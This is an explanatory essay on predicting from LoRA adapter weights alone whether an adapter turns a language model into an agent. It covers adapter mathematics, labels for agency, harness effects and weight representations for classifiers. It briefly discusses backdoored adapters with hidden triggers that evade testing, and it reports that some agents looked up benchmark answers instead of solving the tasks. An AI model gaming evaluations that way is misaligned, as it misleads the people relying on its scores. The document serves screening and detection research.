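# Telling from an adapter's weights alone whether it makes a language model an agent

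## What an adapter is, and why anyone would judge it without running it

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one piece at a time. Its behaviour depends on its weights, which are billions of numbers, mostly in large matrices, set during training. When a company publishes those numbers, anyone can download the model, run it and change it. The usual way to change it is fine-tuning, which means training the model further on a smaller set of examples chosen for a purpose. The examples might be legal summaries or records of a program operating a web browser.

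Full fine-tuning changes every weight in a model, so each new version takes up as much storage as the original. An adapter avoids this because it is a small file of extra weights. Attaching it changes the behaviour of the original model, called the base model, without changing that model's own weights. People share adapters on hubs, which are websites such as Hugging Face and CivitAI where anyone can publish and download models. A hub receives a file of numbers and whatever the publisher chose to write about it.

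Weights-only reading means trying to predict what an adapter does from its weights, without running the adapted model. Researchers have used it to recognise the subject of an image adapter and to find hidden triggers. It is much less clear whether the method could also detect an adapter that turns a question-answering model into one that carries out tasks by itself.

### Low-rank adapters

Nearly all the adapters in this research follow a design that Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced at Microsoft. The name is short for low-rank adaptation. (In that paper "adapter" means an older technique that inserts extra layers into a network; the word has since spread to LoRA files as well.)

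A weight matrix W in the base model turns an incoming vector x into Wx. Full fine-tuning would replace W with W + ΔW, where the weight update ΔW has as many entries as W. Hu and colleagues freeze W and restrict the update to the product of two thin matrices, B and A, so the layer computes Wx + BAx. If W is 4,096 by 4,096 and the adapter's rank is 16, then B is 4,096 by 16 and A is 16 by 4,096. *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) gives the number of entries to store as the rank times the sum of the layer's inputs and outputs. In this example that is 16 × 8,192 = 131,072 entries, 128 times fewer than the roughly 16.8 million in ΔW.

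The 16 in this example is the rank, the number of independent directions in the update. For any input, the update adds a mixture of at most 16 fixed directions to the layer's output.

Training starts with random numbers in A and zeros in B, so the adapted model begins identical to the base model and diverges from it during training. The two matrices alone do not determine how strongly the adapter changes the model, because a separate constant scales their product BA.

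Hu and colleagues guessed that the change a model needs for a new task has a low "intrinsic rank", so a narrow update could be enough. On GPT-3, OpenAI's 175-billion-weight model of 2020, a rank of one or two was enough for tasks they tried, in matrices whose full rank was 12,288. Using rank 4 and adapting only two kinds of matrix reduced the file for each new task from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. A hundred versions of GPT-3 would then take about 354 gigabytes rather than 35 terabytes. Switching the base model to a different task is also quick, since it only requires subtracting one BA and adding another.

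### Singular values and directions

The raw entries of B and A are hard to interpret because different entries can give the same behaviour. For example, doubling every number in B and halving every number in A changes the file but not the product, so the behaviour stays the same. Researchers therefore often work with ΔW itself and split it into simple components using a standard method, the singular value decomposition.

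Each component has an input direction, an output direction and a strength, which is its singular value. Suppose a component has strength 3 and an incoming vector extends 0.5 units along the component's input direction. The component then adds 3 × 0.5 = 1.5 units along its output direction. If the incoming vector has nothing in the input direction, the component adds nothing. A rank-16 update is a sum of at most 16 such components, which one can sort from strongest to weakest.

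*Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights* (Africa, Heine and colleagues, 2026), a UK AI Security Institute paper on adapters that produce child sexual abuse material (CSAM), describes an adapter as having to detect a cue that its concept is relevant and then push the network's internal state in some direction. In the idealised case of a single component, ΔW = γwaᵀ, where a is the cue, w the push and γ the strength. For an input x, the update adds γ(aᵀx)w to the output. The output direction of the strongest component is then w (up to its sign), whatever γ is, so rescaling the adapter cannot hide w.

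Real adapters have several components in each of many matrices, and no single component necessarily matches something a person would name. A single direction could plausibly represent the subject of a picture, but it seems less likely to represent skill at keeping to a plan over fifty steps of a task.

### Tools, agents and a small download

Some proposals for governing AI would permit tools and restrict agents. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) argue that much of the danger comes from combining superhuman ability with agency, by which they mean the ability to change the world to achieve goals. They ask policymakers to favour "Scientist AI", a kind of system that would explain observations and assign probabilities to answers but would not act.

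*Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) makes proposals that are closer to draft law. Anthony Aguirre, who is affiliated with the Future of Life Institute but writes here for himself, would encourage "Tool AI" and put the heaviest duties on the makers of systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence. These makers would face strict liability, paying for harm even without fault, and would need a national authority to approve their safety plans before training. A very capable, very general system could keep ordinary fault-based liability if it were "passive", meaning hardly able to take actions or complete complex multistep tasks without direct human involvement.

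Aguirre's definitions cover modified versions of a system as well as the one its maker ships. Passivity has to hold "even under modest modification", and strong autonomy includes any system that "can easily be made to perform" many-step tasks. A bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled in September 2026 has a similar clause, though it would ban superintelligence rather than agents in general. According to their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the ban covers systems that can "easily be modified to exhibit" the forbidden capabilities. The bill is unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress, as Cappelletti (2026) reported in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*.

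Suppose a developer releases a general, expert-level but passive model. Under Aguirre's tiers, it counts as strong in two of his three properties, which calls for registration before training, and for audits and a safety case (a documented argument that the risk is acceptable) before deployment. Then, perhaps a year later, a stranger uploads an adapter that makes the model a competent agent. The combination is strong in all three properties. The base model arguably was too, since a modification as modest as attaching a 35-megabyte file was enough to make it autonomous.

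An agency-conferring adapter is one that substantially raises a base model's success at multi-step tasks in which the model chooses and takes actions. The policy question is whether a hub or a regulator could identify such adapters among uploads by their weights, reliably enough to act on the result. The question presupposes that a small adapter can have such a large effect. The original LoRA experiments do not settle that, because Hu and colleagues tested language understanding, text generation, conversation summaries and the translation of questions into database queries, but not agents.

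### Reading the weights or running the model

The natural way to find out what an adapter does is to attach it and run the model. This works for one adapter, but *Evaluation without Generation* (Suriyakumar, Sekhari and colleagues, 2026) explains why it is impractical for a hub. CivitAI alone reports hundreds of thousands of new LoRAs trained in a single month. Testing each one means loading it into its base model, choosing prompts, generating outputs and reviewing them. Testing agents would take even more work, because one trial can involve dozens of model calls and needs a working environment, such as a browser or a file system, for the agent to act in.

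Tests also cover only the inputs the tester thinks of. An adapter can carry a backdoor, which is behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. A tester who does not know the trigger will most likely see a harmless model, however long the test runs, even though the weights that produce the hidden behaviour are in the file.

A tester could use the publisher's description to decide what to look for. But Africa and colleagues surveyed image adapters on a large hub and found that descriptions are often incomplete and that an attacker controls what they contain. Adapters shared privately may have no description.

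Trying to generate CSAM is unlawful in several jurisdictions, including the United States, regardless of intent or success, so an auditor cannot simply run a suspect adapter to see whether it produces any. This is the main reason for both of these 2026 papers, but it applies only weakly to agents, because it is legal to watch a model book a pretend flight in a sealed test environment. For agents, the case for reading only the weights rests on cost, unknown triggers and bad descriptions, along with some caution about giving an unknown agent real tools.

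Running the adapted model measures the adapter's effect directly. An evaluator might see it finish 60 tasks out of 100, for example, where the base model finishes 10. A classifier that reads weights can only find that an adapter resembles others whose effects somebody measured earlier, and the resemblance may be unrelated to those effects. Suriyakumar and colleagues note that weights carry marks of the particular dataset and of the training recipe, such as the rank, the learning rate and the overall size of the update. A classifier can score well by detecting either without picking up anything about harmful content.

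Suriyakumar and colleagues use a compromise. They attach the adapter to an image model, feed in random noise (1,024 samples in their controlled experiments), record the network's internal activity and train a classifier on the averages. They never produce a picture, but the adapted model does run, so the method is not strictly weights-only. On some image models, a classifier on compressed raw weights scored higher, though they attribute that advantage to dataset marks.

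They also point out that capability is not a property of an adapter alone, because whether an adapter counts as harmful depends on how people will use it and what a platform will tolerate. Agency also depends on the base model and the available tools, since the same adapter might do a great deal for one base model and little for another, and an agent without tools cannot act. A verdict from weights alone is therefore always a prediction about how an adapter will behave with a given base model under assumed conditions of use.

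### Scoring a detector

A detector typically gives each adapter a score, and someone then picks a threshold and flags the adapters that score above it. Two numbers describe how well this works. Suppose three adapters that make a model an agent score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and four harmless ones score 0.8, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1.

AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a randomly chosen positive scores above a randomly chosen negative. There are 3 × 4 = 12 pairs here, and the agency-conferring adapter scores higher in 10 of them, so the AUROC is 10/12, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.0.

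The false-positive rate is the share of harmless adapters that the detector flags, and it depends on the threshold. At a threshold of 0.5, the detector catches two of the three adapters that make a model an agent, and flags one harmless adapter in four. Raising the threshold to 0.85 lowers the false-positive rate to zero, but the detector then catches only one of the three.

AUROC is convenient for comparing methods because it needs no threshold, but a hub has to choose one. With 200,000 harmless adapters a month, even a 1% false-positive rate means 2,000 are wrongly flagged.

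### From small image networks to a field

Learning from weights began with a simpler target, a network's accuracy. For *Predicting Neural Network Accuracy from Weights* (2020), Unterthiner, Keysers and colleagues trained about 120,000 small image classifiers at Google, each with 4,970 weights, on four datasets and with widely varying training settings. Decision trees then predicted each classifier's accuracy without running it on any images. They used only 56 summary statistics, such as the mean, variance and percentiles of the weights in each layer, and reached an R² above 0.98 on every dataset, where 1 is perfect prediction and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. Predictors ranked networks less well when the dataset or design was new to them. On a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 a random one, they scored 0.85 to 0.93 on networks trained on the same dataset, 0.60 to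 0.80 on networks trained on a different one, and 0.28 to 0.59 on much larger networks of another design. The training settings alone also predicted accuracy well, with an R² of about 0.92 to 0.94. Unterthiner and colleagues acknowledged that testing a network on held-out data would be a very strong baseline, but their main aim was to understand training, not to replace tests.

Later work replaced hand-picked statistics with learned ones. For *Hyper-Representations*, a doctoral thesis at St. Gallen, Schürholt (2024) assembled large populations of trained networks, called "model zoos", and trained another network to compress their weights into short codes without using any labels. Schürholt could use the codes to predict how well a network performed, how far its training had got and which settings its maker had used, and also to generate new working weights. By 2026 there was enough of this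 work for Han, Wang and colleagues (2026) to name and survey the field in *A Survey of Weight Space Learning*. The survey covers accuracy prediction, encoders that ignore the arbitrary order of a network's neurons, and models that generate weights directly. It lists scaling to large models as an open question. Adapters avoid part of that problem because they are far smaller than the models they modify, and all the adapters for one base model are changes to the same fixed set of weights.

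## Deciding what counts as conferring agency

A detector learns from adapters already labeled positive or negative. Unterthiner and colleagues had an obvious label for their image classifiers, because anyone can measure accuracy on test images. Agency has no standard measure, and a detector can at best learn what its label captures. Of the four plausible labels, two describe how the publisher trained the adapter and two describe how well the adapted model performs.

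### Four candidate labels

An adapter can be labeled as conferring agency if its training data contained action sequences, which are records of an agent's commands and their results. Researchers who train their own adapters already know whether the data contained them, but for adapters from a hub they have to trust the publisher's description. This criterion excludes adapters that learned to act without any recordings. It also doesn't account for how much an adapter learned, so one that does chores in a simulated household counts the same as one that can run a company's servers.

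An adapter could also be counted as conferring agency if its training objective rewarded completed tasks. This usually means reinforcement learning (RL), where the model makes its own attempts and training strengthens whatever led to a reward, whereas supervised training has the model imitate example outputs. This label takes as little work to assign as the first and depends on the same descriptions. However, it misses adapters trained to imitate competent agents and includes adapters from failed RL runs.

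Both labels fail in an experiment by Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), reported in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* They trained two adapters for the same seven-billion-parameter model on the same 200 search questions, one by imitating expert search sequences and the other by RL with a reward for correct answers. On test questions where the second search depends on the result of the first, the base model answered 36.3% correctly on a single try. The RL adapter lowered that to 33.5%, and the imitation adapter lowered it further. A detector trained on either label would have learned to call one of these adapters agency-conferring, even though both made the model less accurate on these questions.

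**A capability gain above a threshold** comes closest to the definition of an agency-conferring adapter. The gain is the adapted model's score minus the base model's under the same conditions. Measuring it is expensive. For the *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues ran 21,730 agent trials across nine models and nine benchmarks for about $40,000, or $1.84 a trial. At that rate, testing 1,000 adapters on 100 tasks each would cost about $184,000, though small base models should be cheaper to run. Setting up a single benchmark could take a person-week before they built shared software for it. Scores can also mislead, as when some agents looked up a benchmark's answers on Hugging Face instead of solving the tasks.

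**An absolute score above a threshold** takes almost as many trials to measure as gain over the base model, because it saves only the base model's trials. *W2T* (2026) predicts an absolute score from an adapter's weights, namely its accuracy on ARC-Easy, a set of multiple-choice questions. If every adapter in a population has the same base model and takes the same test, gain is the absolute score minus a constant, so the two labels rank the adapters identically. They diverge when the population mixes base models, because a strong base model can pass an absolute threshold with an adapter that does nothing.

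### Three invented adapters

The following adapters and their numbers are invented. Each adapter attaches to a different base model, and an evaluator runs each pair on the same 100 tasks.

- Errand raises success from 25% to 80%. Its publisher used RL, supplying task descriptions and a program that checks whether the task is done, but no recorded actions.
- Tune-up raises success from 78% to 82%. It imitates 5,000 recorded agent sessions.
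- Syntax raises success from 5% to 60%. It learned from a few hundred single commands, and all it does is repair the command format. Its base model usually chose sensible actions but wrote them in a form that the test software rejected.

| Label | Errand | Tune-up | Syntax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data contained action sequences | no | yes | no |
| Objective rewarded completed tasks | yes | no | no |
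| Gain of at least 20 points | yes (+55) | no (+4) | yes (+55) |
| Absolute score of at least 70% | yes | yes | no |

Each label sorts the three adapters differently. Tune-up passes the absolute threshold because its base model was already a good agent. Its four-point gain is within the noise for 100 tasks. Errand and Syntax have the same gain, so no gain threshold can separate them. But if the software had accepted slightly malformed commands, Syntax's base model might have scored 57% by itself, which would have reduced Syntax's gain to three points.

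### Capability depends on the surrounding software

The software around an agent, usually called a harness or scaffold, presents the task, passes the model's commands to tools, returns the results and decides when to stop. If S(W, H) is the score of a model with weights W in harness H, the capability gain of an adapter is

gain = S(W + ΔW, H) − S(W, H).

All three ingredients matter: the base model W, the adapter's update ΔW and the harness H.

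Changing H alone can greatly alter a score. According to *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45.9% of SWE-bench Pro, a set of programming tasks, in a standardised harness and 55.4% in Claude Code. On CORE-Bench Hard, a test of reproducing published computational research, the leaderboard's page for *Claude Code* lists 77.8% for the same model, while its page for *Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025)* lists 42.2% and 33.3% with two other harnesses. Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, found smaller differences of 0 to 8 points between harnesses for the same model, although the amount of text processed per solved task differed by up to a factor of 40.

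*Polar* (2026) describes a real case close to Syntax, in which one four-billion-weight Qwen model was trained with RL inside several coding harnesses. Success rose from 3.8% to 26.4% in Codex, OpenAI's harness, but only from 34.6% to 35.2% in Qwen Code, the model's native harness. *Polar* attributes the large jump to Codex's unfamiliar way of issuing actions and submitting work. Under a threshold of a 20-point gain, the Codex training would count as conferring agency, even though the trained model in Codex still did worse than the untrained one in Qwen Code.

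Lyu (2026), in *Same Answer, New Box*, measured the format effect directly, on multiple-choice questions rather than agent tasks. RL on mathematics had taught the models to put their final answer in a marked box, which is where many scoring programs look. The base models often gave the same answer in an ordinary sentence, which those programs missed. On 500 science questions, one model's gain was 30.6 points when the scoring program read only the box, but 9.8 points when it read both forms in the same outputs. Across four pairs of base and trained models, reading both forms removed 82% of the reported gain. It removed almost none for a larger pair with 32 billion weights, because that base model already used the box when asked.

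Lyu could rescore saved outputs, but an evaluator can't do this with agent tests, because a rejected command changes everything that happens afterwards. The evaluator has to rerun the base model with software that rejects fewer commands.

Whether Syntax should count as positive depends on what the label is for. Someone who has only the strict software gets a working agent by downloading Syntax, but anyone able to write a better parser could get nearly the same agent without it. For a hub, the more useful label is probably the gain over the base model in the best harness the evaluator can find, with the harness recorded next to the label.

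### What the weights settle

If the base model, harness and tasks are fixed, the adapter's weights determine the probability of every output and therefore the expected score, but it is hard to compute this behaviour from the weights without running the model.

Rice's theorem, a 1953 result about computer programs, does not rule out telling from an adapter's weights whether it makes a language model an agent. The theorem states that no algorithm can decide, for every possible program, whether the program has a given behavioural property, unless all programs have the property or none do. It covers an unlimited class of programs that can use unlimited memory, whereas a language model on a real computer has a fixed number of weights, fixed numerical precision and a maximum input length. Someone could therefore in principle try every input, although with a vocabulary of 100,000 text pieces there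 are 10^5,000 inputs of just 1,000 pieces.

In *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (2024), Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange asked whether any input makes a transformer encoder produce a given output. Transformers are the type of network behind most language models, and encoders are transformers that read text without generating it. The question is undecidable (no algorithm always answers it correctly) for idealised encoders that accept inputs of any length and have precision that is unlimited or grows with the input. Limiting the input length or using fixed-width arithmetic makes it decidable, but still extremely hard in the worst case. In *Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (2025), Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin proved that checking whether two fixed-precision transformers behave identically can take memory that grows exponentially with their size. In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General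 Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026), Gumbau Mezquita draws the same distinction for finite systems in general. A safety property of a single fixed system is decidable, though intractable in the worst case, and the problem becomes undecidable only when a guarantee must cover all finite systems.

The theorems rule out a fast method that is right about every possible network, but not a detector that is right about 95% of the adapters people upload. Sälzer and colleagues note that incomplete methods remain possible. They ask whether some input exists that triggers a given output, which is closer to searching for a backdoor than to measuring average success. Anyone can estimate average success by running the tasks with a step limit. The limit matters because an agent that can write files and run forever effectively has unlimited memory, and questions about what it will eventually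 do can become undecidable again.

### Adding an ability or bringing one out

Syntax's base model could already do most of the tasks. In *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) distinguish eliciting, where training brings out an ability the model already has, from teaching, where training adds one it lacked. They point out that accuracy alone can't separate the two, because a hidden ability and an absent one can give the same score before training. The difference matters for safety because someone with little data or computing power may be able to bring out a hidden ability.

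One test is to give the base model many tries. A model with a 5% chance of completing a task on each try has a 96% chance of completing it at least once in 64 tries. Zhai and colleagues define an expansion of capability as solving at least one problem that the base model would never solve, even with unlimited tries, and an efficiency improvement as solving more reliably what the base model could already solve. They also limit how many times the agent can use its tools in each try, since some problems need several searches in a row.

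With 64 tries at each of the 100 two-step search questions, the base model solved 77, the RL adapter 81 and the imitation adapter 73. The RL adapter solved five that the base model had missed, and lost one. Zhai and colleagues read this as an expansion of what the model can do, but five questions and one base model are weak evidence, and the base model might have solved those five with more tries. In their own analysis, RL mostly shifted probability towards search strategies the base model already used, which sounds more like bringing out an ability than adding one.

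The training method also doesn't show whether an adapter creates agency or elicits what the model already had. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) rejects the rule that supervised training elicits capabilities and RL creates them, because a gain after either method could come from elicitation or creation.

Donoway and colleagues propose measuring how much information training puts into the model. Before each training example, they record how many bits the current model would need to encode the correct answer, which is higher when the model gives that answer a lower probability. They add these up and subtract the number of bits the final model would need for the same number of new examples. Suppose the first example takes 6 bits, the next three take 1 bit each, and the final model needs 1 bit per example. Training then added 9 − 4 = 5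 bits, which is very little. If the number of bits instead falls steadily from 6 to 1 over 100 examples, the result is about 350 − 100 = 250 bits. *Bits That Count*, which applies the measure to real models, reports that eliciting takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching to reach comparable performance, and sometimes takes only one example. A hub can't calculate this from an uploaded adapter, because the calculation requires the training log.

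### Very small updates can have large effects

If a model already has an ability, a tiny update can bring it out. In *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals*, Ward, Riechers and Shai (2025) trained a rank-1 adapter for Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 1,000 worked solutions from DeepSeek R1, a model that reasons at length before answering. The adapter changes seven matrices in every layer but has less than 0.03% as many weights as the base model.

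| Test | Base model | Rank-1 adapter | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 23.3% | 50.0% | 60.0% |
| MATH500 (mathematics) | 83.4% | 91.0% | 92.2% |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 49.0% | 58.1% | 59.1% |

The adapter recovered between 73% and 90% of the gain from full fine-tuning. Most of the effect came from the parts that modify the network's feed-forward blocks, which process each position in the text separately. Without those parts, the model did worse than the base model on one of the three tests. Ward and colleagues tested only one model, mostly on mathematics, and didn't include any agent tasks. Long reasoning probably helps an agent, but their results don't show that a rank-1 adapter can turn a model into one.

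In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 76% to 91% by training only 13 numbers (26 bytes) with RL. Supervised training of 13 numbers reached only 83%. The baseline is a little uncertain, since another comparison in the paper uses a score of 88.2% from earlier work for the same base model, which would make the gain much smaller.

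A detector could measure an adapter's size by the count of stored numbers, the rank or the overall magnitude of ΔW. These results show that the count and the rank can be tiny while the effect is large, so a filter that ignored small files or low-rank updates would miss such adapters. They show much less about magnitude. Morris and colleagues pass their 13 numbers through fixed matrices to produce updates across the whole network, and those updates need not be small. *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* (2025) describes a test that reduces an RL update to its strongest component, which has rank 1, but scales that component up to the full update's magnitude. *On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR* (2026) cites earlier work in which a model with such an update reasoned about as well as the fully trained one.

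Size also depends on the training method. *Dense Supervision, Sparse Updates* (2026) applies a similar cut, keeping the strongest 1% of components at the original magnitude. The cut preserved all the gains on two mathematics tests in models that had learned from a teacher's feedback on their own outputs, but it substantially damaged models that had learned by supervised training. A detector that relied on how concentrated an update is might therefore detect the training method, and score well on a label based on the training objective without measuring capability gain.

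## Putting the weights into a form a classifier can use

A classifier needs each adapter as a list of numbers. Using the raw contents of the adapter's file works badly, because many different files make exactly the same change to the model.

### One update, many files

A small example is a rank-1 adapter for a 2 × 2 weight matrix. Let B be the column (1, 2) and A the row (3, 4). Their product BA has rows (3, 4) and (6, 8). Doubling B to (2, 4) and halving A to (1.5, 2) changes every number in the file but leaves BA the same, so the adapted model behaves as before. A rank-1 update has one nonzero singular value, equal to the length of B times the length of A. This is also unchanged, at √5 × 5 ≈ 11.18 before the rescaling and 2√5 × 2.5 ≈ 11.18 after it.

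Higher ranks allow much more freedom. If G is any invertible r × r matrix, then

(BG)(G⁻¹A) = BA,

so the pairs (B, A) and (BG, G⁻¹A) are the same adapter. In the example, G was just the number 2. At rank 16 it has 256 entries, and each adapted matrix in the model can have its own G. Nobody needs to apply G on purpose for this to cause trouble. Training starts from random numbers in A, so two runs on the same examples can reach similar updates through quite different factors.

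G can also mix the components of an adapter. Suppose B has the columns (1, 0) and (100, 1), and A has the rows (1, −100) and (0, 1). Each column-times-row piece contains an entry of size 100, but the large entries cancel and the product is the identity matrix. Someone who judged the pieces separately would think both were enormous. *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) proves more generally that, under certain conditions, deleting one column of B and the matching row of A can change the update by any amount from its smallest singular value upwards, depending only on how the file factors it. It therefore makes little sense to talk about "the third component" of an adapter until someone has fixed the factorisation.

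BA is also scaled by a constant, usually α/r, where α is a setting the publisher chooses. Two adapters with identical B and A but α values of 16 and 32 differ in strength by a factor of two. *Preference Tuning as Spectral Update Reorganization* (2026) therefore applies the constant first and then decomposes the scaled product, never B or A separately. A detector can ignore the constant if every adapter in its population uses the same one, but adapters uploaded to a hub will have different constants.

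### Summary statistics

Singular values depend only on the product, so no choice of G can alter them. Han and colleagues call such a property invariant. Researchers often condense the singular values further, into a few statistics per matrix. Paul (2026), in *Spectral Geometry of LoRA Adapters Encodes Training Objective and Predicts Harmful Compliance*, gives definitions of the usual ones, where σ₁ is the largest singular value:

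- The Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of the squared singular values, and measures the overall size of the update.
- Stable rank is the squared Frobenius norm divided by σ₁². It is 1 when a single component does everything, and r when all r components are equally strong.
- Entropy is −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, where pᵢ is the share of σᵢ in the sum of the singular values. It rises as the strength spreads over more components.
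- Effective rank is e raised to the entropy, which turns the entropy back into a rough count of components.

Two rank-2 updates can have the same size and different shapes:

| Singular values | Frobenius norm | Stable rank | Entropy | Effective rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 and 0 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 and 3 | 5 | 1.56 | 0.68 | 1.98 |

The rank a publisher declares is a poor substitute for these. Ahnouch and Elaachak (2026), in *Spectral Rank Certification for Foundation Model Adapters*, audited 684 adapted matrices from 26 public adapters and counted only the components that stood out from random noise. The count was usually far below the declared rank. It also differed systematically from another common measure, the number of components needed to keep 95% of the update's energy, so "effective rank" can mean different things in different papers.

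Some published statistics are not invariant to rescaling A and B. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) uses the logarithm of the ratio of B's norm to A's norm as one of its features. Doubling B and halving A quadruples that ratio without changing the model. The ratio might still carry information about the adapter's training, because B starts at zero and A does not, but a publisher can set it to any value by rescaling the two matrices in this way.

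Invariant features can still discard information the classifier needs. If B in the first example is negated to (−1, −2), the update's rows become (−3, −4) and (−6, −8), the negative of the original, but its singular value is still 11.18. None of the statistics in the table changes. If an update pushed a model towards persisting with a task, its negative would, at least roughly, push the model away from persisting, but a detector that used only singular values would give both updates the same score.

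Paul therefore adds direction features, which use the cosine of the angle to compare an adapter's strongest output directions with those of an average harmless adapter. The cosine is 1 when two directions coincide and 0 when they are perpendicular. The decomposition leaves the sign of each direction arbitrary, so the absolute value of the cosine is safer than the signed value in Paul's formula. *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone* (Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues, 2026) describes a backdoor detector built mostly from singular-value statistics, without direction features.

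### Keeping the directions without the ambiguity

Putterman, Lim and colleagues (2024), in *Learning on LoRAs*, made the first broad comparison of ways to feed adapters to a metanetwork, a neural network that takes another network's weights as input. They tested five designs. One passes the raw entries of B and A to a small neural network, and another passes only the singular values.

**Alignment to a template** starts by picking one adapter from the training set as a reference, with factors B\* and A\*. For every other adapter, the method finds the rotation or reflection Q that brings BQ and QᵀA as close as possible to B\* and A\*. This classical problem has an exact solution, computed from the singular value decomposition of the small r × r matrix BᵀB\* + AA\*ᵀ. However, Q cannot undo stretching. In the rank-1 example, Q can only be 1 or −1, so alignment could fix a flipped sign in both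 factors, but (B, A) and (2B, A/2) would still have different aligned factors.

**Multiplying out** means computing BA and using all of its entries. This removes the ambiguity completely and loses no information, but it gives up the main advantage of an adapter, its small size. For a rank-16 adapter on a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, the classifier has to read 128 times as many numbers. In timing tests on adapters sized for the GPT-3 family, this design ran out of memory on the largest ones.

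**GL-net** gets nearly the same effect at a much lower cost. (GL stands for "general linear", the mathematical name for the group of invertible matrices.) G acts on the inner side of B and A, between the two factors, so a layer can safely multiply them on their outer sides. GL-net learns two matrices Φ and Ψ, and replaces B with ΦB and A with AΨᵀ. If the file contains BG and G⁻¹A instead, the G passes through the layer and cancels at the end:

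(ΦBG)(G⁻¹AΨᵀ) = ΦBAΨᵀ.

Han and colleagues call such a layer equivariant, since changing its input by G changes its output in a matching way. Putterman and colleagues prove that every equivariant linear layer has this form. Φ and Ψ also shrink the factors from thousands of rows or columns to about 32, so their product is a 32 × 32 matrix with 1,024 entries. An ordinary neural network then makes the prediction from those entries.

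The small example shows why this works. Let Φ and Ψ both be the row (1, 1), so each adds up entries. Then ΦB = 3 and AΨᵀ = 7, and their product is 21. Doubling B and halving A changes the two numbers to 6 and 3.5, but their product is still 21. Negating B changes the product to −21, so GL-net can distinguish an update from its reverse.

GL-net can also include nonlinear layers, which rescale each row of B by a function of the matching row sum of BA, and treat A similarly. Putterman and colleagues often found a single linear layer was enough and left out the nonlinear ones.

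The table compares these designs with the canonical form that *W2T* uses. It lists the computation each needs to prepare one n × m matrix of rank r, in big-O terms.

| Input to the classifier | Same for every G? | Separates BA from −BA? | Preparation cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw B and A | no | yes | (n + m)r |
| Aligned to a template | only for rotations and reflections | yes | (n + m)r² |
| Singular values | yes | no | (n + m)r² |
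| Multiplied out | yes | yes | nmr |
| GL-net | yes | yes | (n + m)r |
| Canonical form | yes, except for ties | yes | (n + m)r² + r³ |

A hub may hold adapters other than plain LoRAs, so a screening system would have to recognise an adapter's format before choosing a method. DoRA, a popular variant, adds a vector that sets the magnitude of each column of the adapted matrix. Its B and A have the same freedom as in plain LoRA, and a metanetwork can take the vector as an additional input. KronA builds its update by multiplying every entry of one small matrix by the whole of another. Its only freedom is to scale one matrix up and the other down.

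### What the five designs could predict

Putterman and colleagues trained three adapter populations. The first has 3,900 rank-4 adapters for the image model Stable Diffusion 1.4, each trained on 21 photographs of one celebrity. The second has 2,046 rank-32 adapters for the same model, trained on different combinations of ten kinds of object, with one picture of each kind in the combination. The third has 2,000 rank-4 adapters for Qwen2, a language model with 1.5 billion weights. They trained these on science questions from the ARC collection, leaving out a random selection of the exams and other sources the questions came from.

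| Target | Raw | Aligned | Singular values | Multiplied out | GL-net |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| How well pictures match prompts (error, lower is better) | 0.99 | 0.18 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.11 |
| Five facial attributes (accuracy) | 72.4% | 87.2% | 77.3% | 89.1% | 91.3% |
| Number of training pictures (accuracy) | 20.9% | 35.2% | 73.1% | 31.6% | 46.8% |
| Accuracy on hard science questions (R²) | 0.11 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
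| Which sources were in the training data (accuracy) | 51.6% | 55.0% | 55.1% | 62.5% | 60.5% |

Raw weights gave the worst result in every row. In theory, a large enough network could learn from examples that different factorisations are equivalent. Putterman and colleagues prove that the raw design can approximate any continuous function that does not depend on G. But when trained on a few thousand adapters, the network mostly memorised them. On the first target, its error was 0.05 on the training adapters and 0.99 on new ones, and an error of 0.99 is no better than guessing.

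The row on training pictures shows how much the best representation depends on the target. Singular values were the best at counting the pictures but poor at identifying which kinds of object an adapter had learned, with 65.6% accuracy for each kind, against 90.4% for GL-net. GL-net seems to have counted by identifying each kind and adding up the answers. Based on its accuracy on single kinds, this strategy should get the count right 46.1% of the time, close to its actual 46.8%. The same strategy would have given the singular values only 21%, so they must reflect the amount of training data more directly.

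This makes the near-perfect results on science questions less impressive than they look. Singular values alone reached an R² of 0.98, although they contain no information about directions and therefore very little about what an adapter learned. The learning rate varied a hundredfold across the population, and the number of passes through the data also varied. Most likely, the metanetworks detected how strongly each adapter had been trained, and this largely determined its score on a test closely related to its training data. Unterthiner and colleagues had found something similar with their image classifiers.

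Classifiers had much more trouble identifying what a language adapter's training data contained. The best design correctly judged whether the data included a given source 62.5% of the time, compared with about 50% for random guessing. This score may slightly understate the method's ability, since exam questions from different sources can be very similar. But an agency detector would need to identify what an adapter had learned as well as how long it had trained.

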